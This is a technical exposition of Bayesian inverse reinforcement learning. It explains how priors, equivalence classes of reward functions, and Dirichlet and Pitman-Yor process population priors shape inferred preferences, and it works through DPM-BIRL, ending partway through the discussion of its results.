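# Nonparametric Bayesian Priors over Reward Functions and What They Assume

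## Inferring reward functions with Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. It suits cases where people reveal preferences through their choices but could not easily write them down, such as when drivers pick a slower road with fewer hills. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the preferences a person might have, and update it as they observe choices. Nonparametric priors are designed for analysts who would rather not fix the form of the answer in advance. These priors still determine which preferences the analysis can find, which ones it defaults to when there is little data on behaviour, and how many kinds of people it identifies.

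### From behaviour to reward

A Markov decision process models someone acting step by step in a world that is partly up to chance. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the further off they are. The reward function R assigns each state, or each state and action, a number for how much the person values it. In a shared kitchen, the states might record whether the sink is full and whether the person is late for work, and the actions might be to wash up or to leave. The probabilities would include how likely the sink is to be full again by evening, and the reward function would describe how much a clean sink and ten lost minutes matter to this person.

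A policy is a rule for choosing, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action. A demonstration is a recorded run of states and actions. Because people look ahead, the reward of the present moment does not explain their choices by itself. The useful quantity is the optimal Q-value, the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

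Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over next states s′, of the largest Q\*(s′, a′))

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning starts with R and searches for the best policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions, usually many, under which a given policy is optimal, and then presents algorithms for inferring R.

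Copying behaviour directly is simpler than inferring a reward function, but a copy is of little use once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from econometrics, where a parallel literature developed independently. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so economists could not tell from past data alone what a lower tax would do. They computed its effect by first estimating what car owners value. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

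### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Large applications of this kind generally produce one best estimate of the reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a typical problem doesn't contain enough information to determine a single reward function. In their example, a person keeps returning to a state s1, which leads at random back to s1 or on to s2 or s3. The person may value s1 itself, or may be trying to reach s2 or s3. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability for every candidate reward function.

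Their calculation needs a prior P(R) and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward. They assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time, so that each choice counts as a separate piece of evidence. They also assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. In the form now standard:

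P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′

This is the Boltzmann likelihood. The number β, the inverse temperature, states how reliably the person picks the better action (Ramachandran and Amir write it as α). Suppose washing up beats leaving by one unit of Q. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; at β = 1 they wash up 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities over all the observed choices, multiplies the result by the prior, and rescales so that everything sums to one:

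P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R)

The result is a posterior distribution over reward functions given the behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, considered the 2007 likelihood an "ad hoc choice" and the weakest point of the approach. They put separate priors on reward functions and on policies given the reward, which lets the analyst infer β too.

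Ramachandran and Amir suggest several choices for P(R). An analyst who is "completely agnostic" can draw each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax. If most states hardly matter, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution around zero fits better. For adventure games, where a locked door makes no difference once the player has the treasure, they used a prior in which the rewards of neighbouring states depend on each other.

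The agnostic prior, which is uniform and independent for each state's reward, makes a strong assumption about the average reward across states: it is probably close to zero. With 100 states and Rmax = 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the chance that it lies further than 0.2 from zero is roughly one in 2,000. This assumption cannot be checked directly from behaviour, because adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change any choice.

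Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system can plan for the posterior mean as if it were the true reward when the only goal is good average performance. The rest of the posterior matters when the system should be cautious or choose what to ask next. The posterior can also be the result itself, as in *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models and treats the width of the posterior as a measure of how many objectives fit a model's outputs.

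In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use the posterior both to act cautiously and to choose which demonstrations to request. They approximate a distribution over Q-values and derive the rewards from it with the equation for Q\* above, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward. They could train on Atari games from raw pixels. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, their method chose the situations from which the expert should demonstrate next, and did substantially better than random choice.

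Their test of caution used 100 random grids of 64 squares. A risk-averse policy here maximises the average return over the worst tenth of cases under the posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, their risk-averse policy scored about 50 in those worst cases, hardly more than the 49 of a policy built for the mean reward. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored −4. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and elsewhere the posterior gave considerable probability to negative rewards, which the optimal policy was not designed to avoid. On squares that no demonstration visits, the posterior rests largely on the prior, so how widely a risk-averse policy steers around them depends on a distribution that someone chose before seeing any behaviour.

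### One reward function or a population of them

So far the unknown has been one person's reward function, and the prior has been a distribution over such functions. When there are too many situations to list, a common prior is a Gaussian process, under which the rewards of similar situations are correlated.

When demonstrations come from several people, we also have to infer the population distribution G, which describes how reward functions vary from person to person. Each person's reward function is a draw from G, and each demonstration is noisy evidence about that draw. A prior on G is a distribution over distributions, usually the Dirichlet process. The Pitman-Yor process generalises the Dirichlet process with one extra parameter. Under both priors, several people can share exactly the same reward function, so people fall into types.

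A Gaussian process prior makes assumptions about how one person's reward varies across situations, while a Dirichlet process prior makes assumptions about how people differ from one another. A model can use both, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the population approach to 2011 work by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, who learned a separate reward for each demonstration under a shared prior. In 2012, Choi and Kim used a Dirichlet process to group demonstrations without fixing the number of types in advance. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built on this model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They simulated 20 demonstrations on a small grid, ten from experts who sought red objects and avoided blue ones and ten from experts with the opposite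 preference. Their program recovered the two groups exactly, whereas a method with a single reward function could only average the two preferences.

A nonparametric model has an infinite-dimensional parameter space, which Orbanz and Teh (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain as a space "of finite but unbounded dimension". Any finite set of data uses finitely many parameters, and more data can use more. Nonparametric models still make assumptions. *Modern Bayesian Nonparametrics*, a NeurIPS tutorial, describes them as replacing traditional assumptions, such as that a parameter is probably small, with structural ones, such as "the function is likely to be smooth".

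### Twenty people

In a small example of the population case, twenty people each have one number, θ, which is the weight they give to others' benefit relative to their own convenience. Each person's reward is their own convenience plus θ times the benefit to others, so only θ has to be inferred. People with θ = 0 are indifferent to others' benefit, and people with negative θ will give up some of their own convenience to make others worse off. An observer watches each person for a while and summarizes their behavior as one noisy reading x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The likelihood is then proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2), which replaces the Boltzmann likelihood, and θ is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

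Researchers do estimate such numbers. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's total reward as its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, so λ = 1 means that others' welfare counts as much as one's own. They found that it generally takes observations of the same agents in more than one group to separate what an agent likes from how much it cares about others. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people who repeatedly chose how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. They sorted people into types using a method other than the Dirichlet process, and classified 21.4 per cent as "Switchers", who kept reversing between cooperation and selfishness. The fixed θ in the example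 is a simplification, because it would describe such people badly.

Suppose one person's reading is 3. If θ is normally distributed in the population with mean 0 and variance 1, Bayes' rule gives this person a posterior mean of 1.5, halfway between the reading and the population mean. Suppose instead that half the population has θ = 0 and half has θ = 4. The posterior probability that this person's θ is 4 is then 98 per cent, and the posterior mean is 3.93. The two calculations use the same reading and likelihood and differ only in the population distribution.

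In practice nobody knows G, so a Bayesian places a prior on it and updates that prior using all 20 readings together. Escobar (1994), in *Estimating Normal Means with a Dirichlet Process Prior*, showed how to compute the answer for this same structure, including the variance of 1. To use a Dirichlet process, the analyst chooses a base measure G0, which Escobar describes as the "best guess" at G, and a concentration parameter α, which measures the strength of belief in that guess.

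### Commitments

An analyst can choose those two settings without noticing what they imply. Escobar's table of expected cluster counts shows that with 20 people and α = 1, the prior implies an average of 3.60 distinct values of θ before any readings. If the number of types reported after 20 readings still reflects that expectation, that number is partly a commitment, meaning a feature of the inferred values that comes from the prior's form or settings rather than the observed behaviour.

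An openly stated assumption differs from a commitment, which shows up in the output and which an analyst may make without knowing it. An analyst can write down "People weigh only their own convenience and the benefit to others," and a critic can dispute it. The choice α = 1 is also stated openly, but it takes a calculation to find what it implies about types. It also takes a calculation to find that a flat prior over the rewards of 100 states implies a peaked prior over their average.

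A commitment in the prior is also different from an error in the model of behaviour, which enters through the likelihood. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a simple example in which a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they can foresee. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the far reward cannot be much better than the near one. The observer would make the same mistake under any reasonable prior, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only make them more confident in it.

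Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from behaviour "highly brittle" when the behaviour model is wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study maximum likelihood inference, which uses no prior. They prove that when actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is adversarial because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions. They also prove that if the probabilities of actions respond smoothly enough to the reward (the technical condition is strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between true and assumed behaviour.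 In their experiments with simulated and human data, small gaps did not produce large errors, which suggests that the constructed case is possible but unlikely in practice.

The example of the 20 people excludes this source of error by design. The readings do scatter around θ with variance 1, so any systematic distortion in what the model infers about the 20 people comes from the prior.

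## What behaviour leaves for the prior to decide

Suppose an analyst watched someone for so long that they knew the exact probability of every action in every state. They still could not identify a single reward function, because a whole set of reward functions produces those same probabilities. Within that set, only the prior determines how probable one reward function is relative to another after Bayes' rule is applied.

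### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The simplest case is the added constant, which changes no choice. (This fails if the person can end the process and collect nothing afterwards, because a positive constant then makes it more attractive to continue.)

Potential shaping is a more general version. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. At each step, add the discounted potential of the state the person enters and subtract the potential of the state they leave:

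R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −Φ(s₀) survives. The person cannot change the state they are already in, so all their options shift by the same amount:

Q\*′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

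In the Boltzmann likelihood, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) then multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Adding a constant c to the reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

In the shared kitchen, suppose γ = 0.9, and a clean sink has a potential of 10 and a full sink 0. Shaping adds 9 for washing up, subtracts 1 for every later step on which the sink stays clean, and subtracts 10 if it fills up again. Washing up and then keeping the sink clean adds a discounted total of 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. So a person who enjoys washing up and is slightly irritated by the clean sink afterwards can act exactly like someone with neither feeling.

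In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how large the set is by grouping reward functions that lead to the same data into equivalence classes. For Boltzmann behaviour with a known β, two rewards are equivalent exactly when potential shaping turns one into the other, possibly combined with a second operation that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, the second operation has no effect.

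Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach the same answer by counting. In their model, the person gets a bonus for keeping choices random. This model is closely related to the Boltzmann model and has the same equivalence classes. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. Behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves one free number per state, which Cao and colleagues identify with the total future reward the person expects from there. These n numbers can take any values, and each set of values gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour. With 100 states and four actions, perfect knowledge of behaviour supplies 300 of the 400 numbers needed to determine the reward function.

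An analyst can shrink the class by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 priors. A shaped reward then qualifies only if, in each state, every action leads to the same expected potential. When the actions' effects vary enough, only constant potentials meet this condition. The prior then removes the ambiguity by giving zero probability to people who care how they reach a state, and the remaining rewards may fit the behaviour badly.

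Behaviour also can't separate the scale of the reward from β. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q-value by c, and the Boltzmann formula contains only the product βQ\*, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If someone washes up 73 per cent of the time, β times the gap in Q between washing up and not is 1. The gap is 1 if β = 1, and 0.2 if β = 5. Observed choices therefore can't distinguish strong preferences acted on erratically from mild preferences acted on consistently. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming β is known. An analyst who infers β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, has to rely on the priors to determine how much of the product is β and how much is reward.

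Knowing β helps a surprising amount. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons between two options carry more information than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much the options differ in value. This inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. If a person never makes mistakes, even a reward of zero everywhere fits their behaviour, because every action is optimal under that reward.

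### The prior inside an equivalence class

Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂ from the same class. They give every possible demonstration the same probability, so the likelihood drops out of their ratio:

P(R₁ | demonstrations) / P(R₂ | demonstrations) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

Data can shift probability between classes of reward functions that predict the same behaviour, and with enough data the posterior may concentrate on the correct class. However much data there is, the posterior within each class is still the prior restricted to that class and rescaled.

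A small example shows how the prior can affect the inferred rewards. Two actions, A and B, have unknown rewards with independent normal priors, each with mean m and variance 1. The person chooses between them so often that the data fix the difference, A − B, at 2, but do not constrain the sum. Under the prior, the sum A + B is normal with mean 2m and variance 2, and it is independent of the difference. Since A is half of the sum plus half of the difference, its posterior is normal with mean m + 1 and variance 1/2.

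Now suppose there is a third option with a known reward of 3. An analyst who chose m = 0 expects A to have a reward of 1 and believes the new option is better with probability 99.8 per cent. An analyst who chose m = 5 expects A to have a reward of 6 and is almost certain that A is better. Both analysts saw the same choices. They cannot settle their disagreement by comparing how well their priors predicted the data, because the predicted difference between A and B has mean 0 and variance 2 whatever m is.

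The split also depends on the prior variances. If A's prior variance were 3 and B's stayed at 1, A would account for three quarters of the difference instead of half, and its posterior mean would be m + 1.5. More choices between A and B would not change this split, but a few choices between A and the new option would.

This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to choose between A and B, since A beats B by 2 under every m. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless when every reward in the class leads to the same result in the intended use. Computing the best policy for the same environment is usually such a use. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the options or their consequences change.

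### Watching the same person elsewhere

Suppose that washing up in a hurry breaks a glass half the time. One person values an intact glass at 10 and a broken one at −10, and another has the opposite tastes. Both expect 0 from the glass, so it affects neither person's choice. With sturdier glasses that break one time in ten, the first expects 8 and the second −8. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards to depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

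The same sensitivity makes a second environment informative. The shaped reward for the sink left the appeal of washing up unchanged at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the later irritations count for less, and washing up brings an extra 9 − (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8, so a person who had that reward would wash up far more readily. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the analyst knows how noisy the choices are, observing behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The reward is found by solving a system of linear equations, and they warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward.

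The leftover constant is the m in the three-option example. It does harm only when the analyst infers some values from a person's choices and takes another from elsewhere, as with the 3.

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner decide where the expert should act next. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary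 squares are all worth the same.

In another test they collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten randomly generated environments, then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. When the ten differed to a similar degree, the worst loss was 2.86 for the version without the first phase, 3.15 for rotation and 18.18 for inverse reinforcement learning in a single environment. In this case, using varied environments reduced the loss much more than selecting them cleverly did. When the ten were unevenly spread, the losses were 12.63, 19.59 and 24.36 respectively.

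Villin and colleagues also prove that such data cannot eliminate all the error in a new environment. Within the available environments, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment adds a second error term, from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. Their bound on this term grows with the square of the largest reward the analyst considers possible. A Bayesian would use a prior instead of that maximum, and the demonstrations would not correct the prior either.

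### Averaging over what remains

Often there is no second environment. An analyst can then pick one reward from the class by a fixed rule, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with a least-squares criterion. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead average the compatible rewards and plan with the resulting centroid, much as Ramachandran and Amir plan with the posterior mean.

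Averaging over reward functions requires weights, and the usual choice is the "agnostic" prior from 2007, which is uniform between fixed limits for each reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that in some environments, a reward drawn from this prior is more likely to make one policy optimal than another. They replace it with a prior that is uniform over a set defined by limits on the value of each state and on how much worse each action is than the best one. If the expert always acts optimally, this new prior gives every deterministic policy the same probability.

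With this prior, if behaviour is Boltzmann and the expert can reach every state, the centroid reward for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most common action in the same state. The person who washes up 73 per cent of the time gets a reward of 0 for washing up and −1 for leaving. The limits on state values are symmetric around zero, so those values average out, and the centroid attaches the whole preference to the act of washing up and none of it to having a clean sink.

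Lazzati and Metelli took behaviour from a simulated ten-by-ten grid and planned with the centroid in a second grid where every arrow moved the agent the opposite way. The resulting policy largely replayed the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to mimic them. This would be a mistake if the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right. The original behaviour isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason, so the replay comes from the prior.

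The prior can also stop being neutral between actions when the environment changes, as Lazzati and Metelli prove with a two-state example. In the original environment, a person in the first state chooses between two actions, both of which leave them there. In the new one, the second action moves them permanently to the other state. Suppose the prior lets the worse action's reward fall up to 2 below the better one's, with the other rewards between −1 and 1. For a very patient person, the probability that staying is optimal is then one third, whereas the two actions were equally likely to be optimal in the original environment. The probability falls because the first action may be the worse one, which lowers the average reward for staying, while the other state's reward is not lowered in this way. Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a tool for averaging and do not claim that people's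 rewards follow it, but their result means that an analyst who wants a neutral prior has to specify the environment in which it should be neutral.

### When the person's irrationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the analyst knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that produces a policy from a reward. Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. It follows from earlier work that, whatever a helper does for such a person, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some compatible reward.

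The natural remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three absurd explanations of any policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The person's only reward is for doing what the policy prescribes, and they maximise it at each step.
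- The person's only reward is for departing from the policy, and they minimise it at each step.

A program for any compatible pair of planner and reward also yields the policy, with one short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and another short instruction, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also adds little length. The explanation that a person pursues their goals competently is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and systematically fail.

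For an expert who always acts optimally, Lazzati and Metelli's centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the alternatives in every state the expert visits, which is the reward function in the second absurd explanation. If the planner is known, a second environment can reveal the error, since a person with real goals won't repeat the same actions when the arrows are reversed. If the planner is unknown, a second environment may not reveal it, because one can build the same absurd pairs for the person's behaviour across all environments together.

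Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a simplicity prior picks the wrong answer also depends on their conjecture that the sensible explanation is clearly longer than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as a bias, and cultures and individuals disagree about that.

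This half of the argument is weaker. The biases are part of the behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to encode them. If people do pursue goals through a flawed planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might be just that planner and those goals, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, since a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison with physics is limited, though, because any pair that gives the right behaviour is enough for prediction, whereas a system that serves someone's goals has to keep the reward and discard the planner. And if the brain doesn't divide neatly into the two, the shortest program won't show which of its parts are the person's wants.

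These replies do not rule out the reversed pair. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit of program length, so if the reversed pair is three bits longer, the odds against it are eight to one. Those odds depend on the programming language used to measure length, and observing more behaviour does not change them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They think a few may be enough to infer the rest from data, and note that people must already share some, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes such an assumption when it requires β to be positive. In a one-step choice, the Boltzmann formula gives identical probabilities if β and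 every reward change sign together, so the person's choices cannot distinguish the two cases, and the requirement excludes the one with negative β.

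## Dirichlet and Pitman-Yor processes over a population of reward functions

A prior on the population distribution G has to specify how probable every possible population is. The Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, does this with only two settings, the base measure G0 and the concentration parameter α.

### Shares of a population

In the example of the twenty people, θ is the weight a person gives to others' benefit. Cut the possible values of θ into three regions: below 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. Any population has some share of its members in each region, and the shares add up to one. G follows a Dirichlet process if, for every way of cutting the values into finitely many regions A₁ to Aᵣ, the shares have this distribution:

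(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αG0(A₁), …, αG0(Aᵣ))

The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its parameters work like head counts, as if the analyst had already counted αG0(A) imaginary people in region A and α in total. If the analyst then learns the exact θ of n real people, each parameter goes up by the number of real people in its region. The updated G again follows a Dirichlet process, with concentration α + n.

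Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, gives the mean of each share as G0(A) and the variance as G0(A)(1 − G0(A))/(α + 1). Suppose G0 is a standard normal distribution, so that the expected share of people with negative θ is one half. The standard deviation of that share is 0.11 when α = 20 and 0.35 when α = 1. With α = 1, there is a 41 per cent chance that the share is either below a tenth or above nine tenths. An analyst might choose a small α to express little confidence in G0, but that choice also makes it likely that nearly everyone's θ has the same sign.

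Dirichlet priors can also be placed on a single reward function, rather than used to describe how people differ. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) does this by requiring the rewards of all states to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixes the scale of the reward and so separates it from β.

### Breaking a stick

The definition by shares imposes a condition for every possible way of cutting up the values, and it isn't obvious that any random G can meet all of them. Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, showed how to build one directly. Start with a stick of length 1, which stands for the whole population:

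1. Draw a fraction v₁ from a Beta(1, α) distribution, and break off that fraction of the stick.
2. Draw a reward function from G0, and assign it to the share of the population that the piece represents.
3. Repeat both steps with what is left of the stick, using a new fraction and a new reward function each time.

The share of the k-th type is therefore

pₖ = vₖ(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₖ₋₁)

The first type has an expected share of 1/(1 + α). After five breaks, an average of 3 per cent of the stick remains if α = 1 and 40 per cent if α = 5. G is a list of separate reward functions with positive shares even when G0 is smooth, so several people can have exactly the same reward.

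Sethuraman proves that this construction agrees with the definition by shares. After the first break, the rest of the procedure is a smaller copy of the whole, so G must have the same distribution as a mixture of one random type, with weight v₁, and an independent copy of G, with weight 1 − v₁. Shares with the Dirichlet distribution above satisfy this equation, and he shows that no other distribution of the shares does.

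### Adding one person at a time

Nobody observes G itself. Averaging over all the populations it could be leaves a rule about people, which is what most programs use. Suppose n people have already fallen into K types, with nₖ people in type k. The next person

- joins type k with probability nₖ/(n + α), or
- opens a new type with probability α/(n + α), with a reward function drawn from G0.

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after a metaphor in which customers choose between occupied tables and an empty one. If α = 1 and twenty people are already divided into types of 12, 5 and 3, the next person joins those types with probabilities of 57, 24 and 14 per cent respectively, and starts a new type with probability 5 per cent.

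The probability of a grouping doesn't depend on the order in which people arrive. With three people, for example, the probability that the first two share a type and the third is alone is 1/(1 + α) × α/(2 + α). The probability that the first and third share a type and the second is alone is α/(1 + α) × 1/(2 + α), which is the same. An algorithm can therefore treat any person as the last to arrive, remove them from their type and choose their type again.

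Under this rule, each new person is more likely to join a larger type, so the prior also favours uneven splits. With twenty people and α = 1, the probability of exactly two types, one with 19 members and one with a single member, is 5.3 per cent, while the probability of two types of ten is 0.5 per cent.

### The Pitman-Yor process

The Pitman-Yor process uses the same rule with different weights. A discount σ, with 0 ≤ σ < 1, changes the weight of an existing type from nₖ to nₖ − σ and the weight of a new type from α to α + σK. The weights still sum to n + α, and at σ = 0 the process is a Dirichlet process. In the stick-breaking construction, the k-th fraction is drawn from Beta(1 − σ, α + kσ), so later breaks tend to remove smaller fractions.

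With σ = 0.5 and the same types of 12, 5 and 3, the next person joins them with probabilities of 55, 21 and 12 per cent, and the chance of a new type rises from 5 to 12 per cent. The discount subtracts the same amount from every type's weight, so a type with twelve members loses 4 per cent and a type with one member loses half. Each new type also makes further new types more likely. Typical populations under this prior have a few large types and a long tail of very small ones, and the number of types grows much faster with the number of people than under a Dirichlet process.

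### Why inference needs a mixture model

So far each person's reward has been known exactly, but an observer sees only behaviour. Placing the process directly on the behaviour would not work. In the example of the twenty people, every reading would be its own type, because readings almost never match exactly.

A mixture model avoids this by adding a layer. The process generates G, each person's θ is a draw from G, and the reading x is θ plus noise. Two people can then share a θ and still have different readings. The observer has to infer who belongs to which type, by multiplying the weights in the sequential rule by the likelihood:

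P(type k | x) ∝ nₖ × P(x | θₖ)

P(new type | x) ∝ α × (the average of P(x | θ) over θ drawn from G0)

Suppose nineteen people already form two types, one with 15 members and θ = 0 and the other with 4 members and θ = 4. Suppose also that α = 1 and G0 is the standard normal distribution. If the twentieth person has a reading of 3, they belong to the smaller type with probability 91 per cent, the larger type with probability 6 per cent, and a new type with probability 3 per cent. A reading of 2 is equally far from both existing types, so the likelihood doesn't favour either. The probabilities are then 72 per cent for the larger type, 19 per cent for the smaller and 9 per cent for a new one. The conclusion that this person is probably indifferent to others (θ = 0) therefore comes from the other people and the rule that weights a type by its size, not from the person's own behaviour.

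### DPM-BIRL

DPM-BIRL (Dirichlet process mixture Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning) was the first system to apply this model to reward functions. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim start from unlabelled demonstrations, without knowing how many people produced them or who produced which. They assume that the reward stays fixed within a demonstration. The model therefore groups demonstrations rather than people into types, and one person who behaves differently on two days can contribute to two types.

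The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being in the left lane or hitting another car. The base measure G0 draws each weight independently, from either a normal or a uniform distribution. The Boltzmann likelihood gives the probability of the recorded actions under those weights.

DPM-BIRL infers the groups and the rewards together by alternating between two kinds of update. It would be simpler to infer a reward from each demonstration separately and then group the results, but a single demonstration is often too short to infer a reward from.

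In the first step, the program reconsiders the type of each demonstration in turn. It removes the demonstration from its current type and proposes a type using the sequential rule, which ignores the behaviour. If the proposed type is new, the program draws its reward weights from G0. It always accepts a proposal that makes the recorded actions more probable, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Choi and Kim need this step because the average over G0 in the formula for a new type has no simple form when the likelihood depends on Q\*. With twenty demonstrations and α = 1, the program proposes a new type for a given demonstration with probability only 1/20. The weights drawn from G0 then have to explain that demonstration reasonably well, so a real type can take a long time to appear.

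The second update changes the reward weights w of each type. Let f(w) be the likelihood of all the demonstrations in the type multiplied by the prior density of w. The program proposes

w\* = w + (h²/2) × (the gradient of log f at w) + hε

where h is a step size and ε is standard normal noise. The gradient pushes the proposal towards weights that fit the demonstrations and the prior better, and the noise lets the program explore. A further accept-or-reject step corrects for the gradient making some moves more likely than their reverse. Repeating the two updates many times produces samples from the joint posterior over types and rewards.

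These samples also supply a prior for someone new. After M demonstrations, a new demonstration has the reward of existing type k with prior probability nₖ/(α + M), and a fresh draw from G0 with prior probability α/(α + M). Choi and Kim reweight these possibilities by the likelihood of the new behaviour and average the rewards. To speed this up, they replace G0 with a single point, the most probable reward under G0 given the new demonstration alone.

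That shortcut favours new types because it uses the likelihood at a well-fitting reward instead of averaging the likelihood over G0, as the exact formula does. For the person with a reading of 3, the likelihood at the best single point, θ = 1.5, is more than four times the average, which raises the probability of a new type from 3 to 11 per cent.

### How well DPM-BIRL did

Choi and Kim measured value loss, the difference in performance under the true reward between the best possible policy and the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward. They compared DPM-BIRL with separate inference for each demonstration and with a 2011 method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which requires choosing a maximum number of types in advance.

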